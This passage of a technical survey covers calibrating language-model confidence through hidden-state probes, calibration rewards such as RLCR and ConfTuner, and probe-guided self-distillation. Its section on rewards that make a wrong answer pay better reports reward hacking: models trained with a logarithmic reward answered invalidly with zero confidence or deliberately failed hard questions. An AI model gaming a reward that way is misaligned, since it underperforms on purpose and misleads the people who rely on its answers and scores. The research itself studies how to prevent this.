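5. **Test on new questions.** They chose the layer and other settings on separate TriviaQA questions, fixed them, and tested the probe on 1,000 new questions from each of four datasets, with ten answers per question.

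In the fourth step, the regression minimizes this quantity over the N training answers:

(1/N) Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, pᵢ) + (1/C) ‖w‖², where pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

The loss is −ln(p) for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. A score of 0.665 gives a loss of 0.41 if the answer is right and 1.09 if it is wrong, as York was. Like the Brier score, this loss is lowest on average when p is the true probability, so the probe's output is already on a probability scale for questions like those in the training set.

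The second term, the regularization, penalizes large weights, and a smaller C makes the penalty stronger. Without it, a probe with 5,120 weights and about 10,000 answers to train on could fit chance patterns in the training set. Xi and colleagues tried eleven values of C and chose 0.005 for Qwen, which is a strong penalty.

More complex classifiers do little better than linear probes. Xi and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the same hidden states. Its ECE was lower than the linear probe's on NQ-open (0.039 against 0.079) but higher on TriviaQA (0.024 against 0.015). *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports no difference between linear probes and two-layer networks. With only 600 training answers, a more complex classifier can do worse. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Sahil Kale found an ECE of 0.104 for logistic regression on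 factual questions and 0.331 for a network with one hidden layer.

### Which token and which layer

A hidden state can reflect only the text up to its own token, so a probe applied before the model starts reasoning can use only the question, while one applied later can also use the reasoning and the answer. The same is true of stated confidence.

Xi and colleagues compared seven token positions for reading activations, from the end of the reasoning to the token that states the confidence. Only the last token before the answer worked consistently across models, datasets and sampling temperatures. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, averaging the hidden states over many tokens worked best on the validation questions.

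Kale measured what solving the problem adds. He trained one probe on hidden states from a prompt that asked the model how likely it was to solve a problem, and another on hidden states from a prompt that asked, after it had answered, how likely its answer was to be right. These are averages over five open models, with the ECE figures taken from a smaller run:

| Type of question | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
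|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.756 | 0.156 | 0.104 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.628 | 0.722 | 0.231 | 0.153 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.668 | 0.275 | 0.224 |

The later probe was better in every domain, but it required 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation because the model had to write its answer first. Kale recovered part of the improvement by training a predictor to estimate the later probe's output from the earlier hidden state. The predictor's AUROC was 0.731 on factual recall and 0.696 on logical reasoning. Such an estimate is useful for deciding whether to send a question to a search tool before the model starts to answer.

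Probes also beat stated confidence both before and after the answer. After the answer, the best probe's ECE was lower by 0.17 on factual recall, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on mathematics, and its AUROC was higher by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.07. The smallest gain was on mathematics before the answer, where ECE was only 0.01 lower.

Probes usually work best on layers in the middle of the model or somewhat later. Azaria and Mitchell expected this, because the first layers mostly process the wording and the last layers prepare the next token. Their probe's accuracy on OPT was 71% at layer 20 of 32 and 64% at the last layer. Kale saw the same pattern in calibration. For Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, the probe's expected calibration error was 0.09 at layer 16 and 0.18 at layer 32.

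Within the middle region, the exact choice of layer matters less. For Qwen, Xi and colleagues found good results from about layer 21 to layer 27 of 40. They also tested the 40 configurations that nearly tied on the validation questions on EntityQuestions, which has short questions about people, places and other named things. The worst configuration had an ECE of 0.079, compared with 0.529 for stated confidence.

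### Probes and stated confidence on factual questions

Xi and colleagues then scored the same answers with both the probe and the model's stated confidence. They did this for Qwen3-14B and for Ministral-3-8B, a smaller reasoning model from the French company Mistral, on four datasets and three measures. The probe won all 24 comparisons, and its ECE was between 5 and 38 times lower. Three of the four datasets are shown here:

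| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Stated ECE | Probe ECE | Stated AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| Qwen, EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| Qwen, SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.705 |
| Ministral, TriviaQA | 66% | 0.247 | 0.023 | 0.669 | 0.919 |
| Ministral, EntityQuestions | 21% | 0.627 | 0.043 | 0.734 | 0.902 |
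| Ministral, SimpleQA | 6% | 0.761 | 0.146 | 0.531 | 0.640 |

Ministral's probe figures for SimpleQA come from an earlier version of the probe, fitted one layer away from the final choice.

The EntityQuestions result for Qwen is the most impressive. The probe was trained only on answers to TriviaQA questions, about 73% of which were right. On EntityQuestions, the model's accuracy fell to 27%, and an ECE of 0.014 means that the probe's average confidence also fell, to within 1.4 percentage points of that accuracy. A probe that had only learned the usual success rate on TriviaQA could not have done this. The result is weakest on SimpleQA, where the probe's resolution was also low.

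The probe learned from thousands of graded answers and the stated confidence did not, which could make the comparison unfair. Xi and colleagues checked this by rescaling the stated confidence with isotonic regression, which uses graded answers to replace each number with the accuracy observed around it, while keeping the numbers in order. On TriviaQA, this brought Qwen's stated ECE down to 0.013, as good as the probe's, but left the AUROC at 0.825, since rescaling can't improve the order. The rescaling also transferred poorly, with an average ECE of 0.274 on the other three datasets, against 0.062 for the probe. Graded answers therefore explain the probe's better calibration on familiar questions, but not its better ranking or its better calibration on new ones.

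The margin is sometimes smaller. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a linear probe had the best Brier score both before and after all the signals were adjusted with Platt scaling, a simpler method with two fitted numbers. After scaling, though, the probe scored only slightly better than the best signal from the model's output (0.184 versus 0.187), and the output signals generally had lower ECE than the probes.

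A probe might also rely on signs visible in the text, such as long or hesitant reasoning. To test this, Xi and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression to the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations, the stated confidence and the token probability of the answer. On TriviaQA this regression had an AUROC of 0.858, better than stated confidence alone but well below the probe's 0.948. Outside TriviaQA its average ECE was 0.332. The hidden states evidently contain information that these four measures do not. However, much of it concerns which questions the model can answer, and the probe is far worse at ranking different answers to the same question.

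### Forecasts and mathematics

Forecasting is a harder test, because nobody knows the answer when the model gives it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained to predict news events. The model reads retrieved news articles, reasons, and then states an answer with a probability. The researchers trained probes on all 36 layers and compared several ways of combining hidden states across the reasoning. They chose a layer 21 covariance probe, which uses how activations vary together from token to token.

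On 3,020 forecasts, the probe and the stated probability ranked outcomes about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. Most of the stated probability's error came from its higher values. Forecasts with a stated probability of about 93% came true 70% of the time, and those at about 75% came true 44% of the time.

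This result supports a weaker claim than the one on factual questions. The two signals ranked the forecasts equally well, so the model's words had lost no information useful for ranking, and a rescaling fitted on past forecasts might have closed much of the calibration gap. The probe was also better calibrated on two other sets of news questions, though by a smaller margin. Its ECE was 0.064 against 0.089 on sports questions, and 0.140 against 0.178 on questions from Al Jazeera's reporting.

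Calibration also depended on the type of probe. Attention probes, which learn to give some tokens more weight than others, ranked forecasts as well as the covariance probe but were consistently overconfident. In contrast to Kale's results, probes at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76, before the model had reasoned. This is probably because reasoning changed little here. When Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version of the forecaster answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the test questions.

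The larger gap also appeared in two general-purpose models without this forecasting training. The probe's ECE was 0.054 against 0.287 for stated confidence on GLM-4.7-Flash, and 0.102 against 0.255 on GLM-4.5-Air. The probes' AUROCs were also higher, by about 0.10 and 0.09 respectively. For GLM-4.7-Flash, this ranking advantage was no longer statistically clear after the researchers removed cases in which the reasoning already revealed the answer.

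Sarfati and colleagues also removed one news article at a time from the forecaster's prompt. In 107 cases, this shifted the stated probability by more than five percentage points but left the written reasoning essentially unchanged. A reader of the reasoning would have had no sign that the missing article mattered, but a probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these cases.

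A probe can rank answers well on math problems and still give the wrong level of confidence. Xi and colleagues applied their TriviaQA probe to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 94% of which Qwen answered correctly. The probe's AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.638 for stated confidence, but its ECE was 0.398, compared with 0.045. Because Qwen got so few answers wrong, most of that error must have been underconfidence. Sarfati and colleagues had better results when they fitted a probe on math problems and tested it on harder competitions. For Qwen3-8B, their probe's AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best alternative signal, and its ECE was 0.083, compared with 0.270.

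They repeated the math test on a copy of the model trained with rewards for well-calibrated stated confidence. The probe still ranked answers better than stated confidence did (0.929 against 0.865), but stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE after rescaling (0.125 against 0.143).

### What a probe costs

Running a linear probe takes almost no computation. For Qwen3-14B, it requires about 5,000 multiplications per answer, on numbers the model has already computed. The effort is in obtaining what a developer needs beforehand.

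Fitting a probe requires access to the model's hidden states, so a company can probe its own closed model, but its customers usually can't. All the probes described here were fitted to open-weight models, and the largest that Xi and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

Probing also requires graded answers, from about a thousand per dataset in Kale's main experiments to roughly 10,000 in Xi and colleagues'. A program can check short answers in trivia and mathematics, but an essay or a piece of advice can be partly right, and there is often no agreed label for the probe to learn from. The probe also learns to predict any systematic errors in the grading.

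Each model needs its own probe. Qwen3-14B's hidden states have 5,120 numbers and Ministral's have 4,096, so a probe fitted to one can't be applied to the other. The best layer to probe also differs. Changing how a model generates text can also make it necessary to refit the probe. When Xi and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.5, refitting Ministral's probe lowered its average ECE from 0.100 to 0.054, but Qwen's existing probe worked as well as a new one.

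## The case for training calibration

Prompting and probing both leave the model unchanged. The argument for changing it is that ordinary training does not reward a model for stating its confidence truthfully. If models lack this skill because nobody taught it, the direct remedy is to teach it. Unlike probing, training would also put the better confidence estimate in the model's own reply, where any user can read it.

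### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on questions that a program can grade. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right, and the model also states a confidence q. Its expected reward is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

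The stated confidence q does not appear in the result, so a model that writes 99% after every answer gets the same reward as one that writes the true probability. A wrong answer and "I don't know" also get the same reward, 0, so guessing has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the tests used to compare models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They proved that when a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade this way. A model that admits when it is unsure will score lower on them than an otherwise identical model that always guesses, so developers who compete on these benchmarks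 have a reason to prefer the model that guesses. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

One proposal is for tests to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions, award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance scores −0.2.

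Measurements of models before and after reinforcement learning fit this account. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this training and less so afterwards. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B while training it on math problems with a right-or-wrong reward. Its average confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American math competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although it got fewer than half right.

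### A loss on the confidence tokens

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans made an early attempt to train calibration in 2022, when they fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers. They set the target confidence to the model's accuracy on a group of similar questions, so if it got 60% of a group right, they trained it to state 60% confidence for every answer in that group. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, object that this treats all the questions in a group as equally hard. Methods developed after the 2022 work computed a target for each question from repeated samples, which takes a lot of compute. SaySelf, for example, used 100 samples for each of 90,000 questions.

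ConfTuner needs no target number, only one answer per question and a grade for it. When a model is about to write its confidence, it assigns a probability to each possible number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner takes these probabilities, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes the expected Brier score:

loss = Σᵢ P(i) × (y − i/100)²

Here P(i) is the probability of writing the number i, and y is the grade, 1 or 0. Suppose the model gives "90" a probability of 0.7 and "50" a probability of 0.3. The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642 if its answer is wrong, and 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.082 if it is right. Training changes the model's weights to reduce the average loss, which moves probability toward lower numbers after wrong answers and higher numbers after right ones.

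The model can't know in advance which case it is in, so it has to compromise. If answers of a certain kind are right with probability p, the expected loss from stating a confidence c is:

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on c, so the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to p.

Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from Wikipedia. Training took about four minutes on four graphics processors. These are averages over HotpotQA and four datasets that the models had not trained on:

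| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |

The improvement in AUROC matters because rescaling the old numbers could not have produced it. The size of the benefit varied between models. Llama's ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.480 to 0.041, but Qwen's fell only from 0.631 to 0.421, even though it had trained on the same kind of questions.

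Some of what the models learned carried over to other ways of expressing confidence. Li and colleagues trained Llama only on percentages, but this also raised its AUROC from 0.572 to 0.651 when it gave its confidence as "high", "medium" or "low". They also trained a copy of Llama to judge GPT-4o's answers, and its confidence in them had a lower average ECE than GPT-4o's own (0.097 against 0.164). The choice of training questions still mattered, since a copy of Llama trained on grade-school math had an ECE of 0.231 on HotpotQA, more than five times that of the copy trained on HotpotQA.

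### A reward for truthful confidence

ConfTuner adjusts confidence after the model has learned to answer questions. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train both skills together with a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what could be wrong, and states a confidence q. Its reward is the usual 1 or 0 for correctness minus the Brier score of its confidence:

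reward = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

The term 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The stated confidence q affects the expected reward only through the penalty (q − p)², which is zero when q equals the true probability p and positive otherwise. Stating the true probability therefore gives the highest expected reward, p².

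Since p² rises with p, the model also gets the highest average score by giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose the model's information gives Glasgow a 60% chance of being the right answer and York a 30% chance. Answering Glasgow with 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, and answering York with 30% confidence scores 0.09. Writing nonsense with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.

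### When a wrong answer pays better

Not every reward for calibration has this second property. A common alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which adds ln(q) to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The best confidence is still q = p, but the expected reward for stating it becomes:

p + p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For Glasgow at 60%, this is 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07. Nonsense with zero confidence earns 0, which is more. The table shows the expected reward for stating the true probability under four rewards:

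| Probability of being right | Correctness only | Minus Brier score | Minus twice the Brier score | Plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculated that under the logarithmic reward, a model earns more from a deliberate error than from an honest attempt whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Doubling the weight of the Brier score creates the same problem below 50%. Damani and colleagues show that to avoid this, the penalty for a right answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong answer by more than the bonus for correctness, at any confidence level. The Brier score meets this condition because its penalties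 never exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero.

Models learn to exploit these rewards. Damani and colleagues built a guessing game with five options, in which a model could also give the invalid answer −1. With the logarithmic reward, the model learned to answer −1 with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) were both 0. With the Brier reward, it was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

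Tan and colleagues found the same behavior on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed. Accuracy on the hardest questions was 21.0% with the correctness reward, 20.3% with the RLCR reward, 9.6% with double the Brier score and 2.0% with the logarithmic reward. Accuracy on the easiest questions fell proportionally less, which suggests the model was selectively failing the hard ones. Some of its replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. The incentive does not always have this effect. When Damani and colleagues tried the logarithmic reward on a similar version of HotpotQA with a larger model, accuracy was only 2.6 percentage points lower than with the Brier reward.

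Tan and colleagues also connected these rewards to Kalai and colleagues' proposal for tests. One can grade an answer under every threshold t from 0 to 1 by treating a stated confidence of q as a decision to answer when t is below q and to abstain otherwise. They proved that, under any weighted sum of these scores, a model cannot raise its expected total by misstating its confidence or answering wrongly on purpose. With weights of 2(1 − t), the total is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward.

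### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one relevant paragraph from a third of the questions and both relevant paragraphs from another third, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They compared RLCR with reinforcement learning for correctness alone:

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
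|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Trained for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Trained with RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the six other datasets, training for correctness made calibration worse and RLCR made it better. An ECE of 0.21 is still large, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge.

RLCR also asks the model to analyze its uncertainty, so the prompt might explain the improvement. To test this, the researchers gave the same prompt to the model trained only for correctness, and its ECE on HotpotQA improved from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward. This is some of the best evidence that a better prompt is not always enough and that a model may need training in calibration.

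RLCR also made the model's confidences more coherent. When the model gave several different answers to the same HotpotQA question, its confidences in them usually added up to about 100%. On other datasets the totals were often above 100%, but still closer to 100% than those of the model trained only for correctness.

The results depend on the model. On HotpotQA, RLCR reached an ECE of 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B but a worse 0.23 with Qwen3-8B. Xi and colleagues tried a similar reward on Qwen3-14B and saw no progress in their longest run of 437 training steps. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. They did little tuning, so their result shows only that the method can be hard to get working.

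The training algorithm may be one reason. RLCR uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that GRPO can learn only from confidence values that the model writes in these samples. If a model writes 90% or 95% nearly every time, there are few samples with 40% to reward. ConfTuner avoids this problem because its loss includes every possible confidence value, however rarely the model would write it.

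### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward also creates a conflict between accuracy and calibration during training. An overconfident model's confident responses are still more likely to be right than its hesitant ones, so making confident responses less likely improves calibration but also removes some right answers. The RLCR derivation doesn't rule this out, because it only shows which behavior earns the most reward, and a training run may still take a poor route toward that behavior.

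DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization) splits each response into two parts. A reward for correctness affects only the reasoning and the answer, and a second reward affects only the confidence stated after them. The second reward increases as the stated confidence gets closer to a target, which combines the answer's grade with the share of the model's eight sampled responses that were correct. Averaging over eight responses makes the target less noisy than a single grade of 0 or 1.

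On five sets of math problems, Qwen3-8B had an average ECE of 0.372 after training for correctness only, 0.139 with RLCR and 0.128 with DCPO. DCPO also produced more accurate answers than RLCR.

RLCR guarantees that a model does best by stating the true probability that its answer is right, but DCPO does not. DCPO's second reward depends on the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the target, and Tan and colleagues note that such a reward does not always make the true probability the best thing to state. Suppose that 70% of a model's responses to a question are right, and that the target gives equal weight to the response's grade and the group's average. The target is then 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. If the model can't tell which answers are right, it does best by always stating 0.85 instead of the true 0.7. The measured ECE suggests that this did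 little harm in practice.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that confidences trained with either method still cluster on a few values, and that right and wrong answers often get the same ones. It attributes this to the use of written numbers, which training can influence only through a reward for the whole number. The paper's method, CREDO, replaces the written number with a readout that training can adjust directly, and had the best accuracy and calibration in the paper's tests on math and code. The clustering may depend on the task, because Damani and colleagues' model used the whole range of confidence on HotpotQA. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier reward but elicits confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer.

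### Supervised training against reinforcement learning

RLCR changes the reward but keeps reinforcement learning. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that developers should finish with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses. The data included questions that asked the model whether its own answer was correct. These are averages over seven tasks:

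| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-4B) | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

GRPO and DPO left the model much worse calibrated than supervised training did, though its ECE was still somewhat lower than at the start. Xie and colleagues attribute that small improvement to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy. AUROC hardly changed with GRPO and fell with DPO.

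Confidence in this experiment means a token probability, such as P(True), and not a number that the model writes. An example shows why the two kinds of training affect this probability differently. Suppose that 70% of the answers of a certain kind are correct, and that the model replies "Yes" with probability s to the question of whether such an answer is correct. Supervised training minimizes this loss:

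−0.7 ln(s) − 0.3 ln(1 − s)

Suppose "Yes" is the right reply 70% of the time, and a model says "Yes" with probability s and "No" otherwise. The loss is lowest at s = 0.7, so the probability of "Yes" comes to match how often "Yes" is right. If reinforcement learning instead gives a reward of 1 for the right reply and 0 for the wrong one, the expected reward is 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s), which is highest at s = 1. The model then does best by always saying "Yes", and the probability no longer reflects the 30% of cases in which "Yes" is wrong.

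The experiment therefore compares objectives as much as training methods. Reinforcement learning for correct replies doesn't reward calibrated probabilities, but adding a Brier term to the reward, as RLCR does, encourages calibrated statements. Xie and colleagues did not test such a reward.

Their result does have a practical use, because most current models end their training with reinforcement learning, and a short supervised stage afterwards can repair some of the damage to calibration. In one test, the model searched for more information only when its confidence fell below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.7, the supervised copy searched on 58% of TriviaQA questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from always searching. The original model's confidences were mostly close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised its search rate only from 25% to 31%.

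### Markers during reasoning

A confidence stated at the end comes too late to prevent a mistake in the middle. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write a special "uncertain" marker while it is still reasoning. Another program can watch for the marker and look up the missing fact. They used GRPO with four rewards:

| | No marker | Marker |
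|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0 |

If a model has probability p of answering correctly, its expected reward is 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. Writing the marker therefore gives a higher expected reward when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. As with RLCR, the model gains nothing from a deliberate error, because an honest attempt with the marker has an expected reward of at least 0. The model receives an additional penalty if it writes the marker more than twice.

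Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Guo and colleagues then added a probe that used the hidden states around the first marker to determine whether to search for more information. On their development questions, 88% of the trained model's wrong answers then triggered a search, compared with 15% for the original model. Of the answers that triggered a search, 83% were wrong, up from 54%.

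Accuracy on the six sets also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of the gain may have come from better formatting. The original model gave its final answer in the requested format only 59% of the time, while the trained model almost always did.

In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the model to state its confidence at the end, using the same reward as RLCR. Its ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy barely changed (34.5% before and 35.8% after). They suggest that this training mostly brought out information about confidence that the model already had, whereas training for the marker changed its later layers more.

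### Effects on accuracy

Calibration training would be a poor bargain if it made answers much worse. In most of these experiments, average accuracy changed by less than three percentage points:

| Method and test | Accuracy of the comparison model | Accuracy with calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| RLCR trained on HotpotQA, six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
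| RLCR, three math datasets | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| RLCR, Ma and colleagues' five math datasets | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| DCPO, the same five datasets | 57.4% | 60.8% |
| ConfTuner, Llama, five datasets | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| ConfTuner, Qwen, five datasets | 56.7% | 56.1% |
| ConfTuner, Ministral, five datasets | 53.9% | 53.3% |

The comparison model is the original for ConfTuner, and one trained for correctness only for RLCR and DCPO.

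Accuracy fell more on some benchmarks than on average. ConfTuner lowered accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, by 3.2 to 5.7 points in all three models. In Ma and colleagues' tests, RLCR scored 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 40.0% for training on correctness alone, though the AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems. Ma and colleagues found a similar loss on one set of programming tasks, where RLCR solved 26.7% and training on correctness alone solved 32.0%.

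DCPO's advantage also depends on which result it is compared with. The model trained for correctness averaged 57.4% on the five math datasets when Ma and colleagues asked it to state its confidence, but 60.4% when they didn't. DCPO's 60.8% is about equal to the best result without stated confidence.

A reward with sound incentives can still fail in practice. Tan and colleagues tested one that combined features of the Brier and logarithmic scores and gave the model, in theory, no incentive to answer wrongly. On the easier problems in one math dataset, accuracy was 33% with this reward and 53% with the correctness reward.

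Supervised training can also reduce accuracy if the examples don't resemble the model's own writing. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the solutions supplied with a set of grade-school math problems, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they instead used correct solutions the model had written itself, accuracy rose to 94.6%.

Damani and colleagues also began one RLCR run on math with 500 supervised examples of uncertainty analysis. This produced the best calibrated of their math models, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after training for correctness alone. They traced the loss to the model's final answers. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Instructing it not to give arbitrary numbers as final answers raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

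## The case for training models to state what a probe reads

A probe gives good confidence estimates, but only to someone who can access the model's hidden states. Training puts the estimate in the model's reply, but the developer has to choose a target, and a single grade of right or wrong is a crude target for a probability. In the hybrid approach, the developer scores the model's answers with a probe, trains the model to state those scores, and then discards the probe. Anyone who reads the reply then gets a number close to the probe's.

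A developer could also keep running the probe alongside the model. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) does this and uses the probe to guide interventions inside the model. But everyone who runs the model then has to run the probe too.

### How Probe-SD works

Xi and colleagues call their method probe-guided self-distillation, or Probe-SD. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. Here the probe is the teacher. For Qwen3-14B, the method has five steps:

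1. The model answers 15,000 TriviaQA training questions 20 times each, at a high temperature so that the responses vary. This produces 300,000 responses.
2. The probe scores each response, and a program rounds the score to a whole number from 1 to 100.
3. The program overwrites the model's stated confidence with this number, both after the final answer and wherever the reasoning mentions a confidence.
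4. A filter picks one response per question whose wording fits its new number.
5. The student trains on 10,000 of these responses.

In the York example, the model stated its confidence twice, once in its reasoning ("My confidence is around 85%") and once in its final line. The program changed both numbers to 66 and left everything else unchanged, including the wrong answer. The model's remark that it was not 100% sure fits 66 at least as well as 85.

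Changing the stated confidence can make a response contradict itself, for example if the reasoning calls an answer "definitely true" and the new confidence is 35. The filter therefore goes through the 20 responses to a question, starting with the one whose score is closest to their average. It rejects responses that state several confidences or conflicting ones. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rates from 1 to 5 how well the tone of each remaining response fits the new confidence, and the first response to get a 5 enters the training set. Neither check uses the correct answer. For Qwen, 14,951 of the 15,000 questions had a response that passed.

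The student starts from Qwen3-14B-Base, the base version of the model. Errors on the few tokens that state the final confidence count three times as much as other errors, because those tokens would otherwise have little influence among hundreds of tokens of reasoning.

Xi and colleagues also tested a variant, Probe-SD-Q, which gives each response the average probe score of all 20 responses to its question. They prefer it because the probe is weak at ranking answers to the same question.

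### Results on factual questions

These are the results for Qwen. The out-of-domain figures are averages over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA:

| Source of stated confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, out-of-domain | AUROC, out-of-domain | Brier, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Original model, isotonic rescaling | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
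| Student, confidence not overwritten | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 | 0.446 |
| Student, empirical accuracy as target | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Student, sampling agreement as target | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Probe-SD-Q | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

Probe-SD reduced ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on the other datasets. For Ministral-3-8B, out-of-domain ECE fell from 0.634 to 0.140 with Probe-SD and to 0.089 with Probe-SD-Q. Isotonic rescaling did as well as Probe-SD only on TriviaQA.

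The third row shows that the new numbers caused the improvement. The student in that row had the same training, but on responses that kept their original confidence, and its calibration barely changed. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 72.9% to 74.9% with Probe-SD, but it rose almost as much in the third-row student, so that gain came from starting with the base model.

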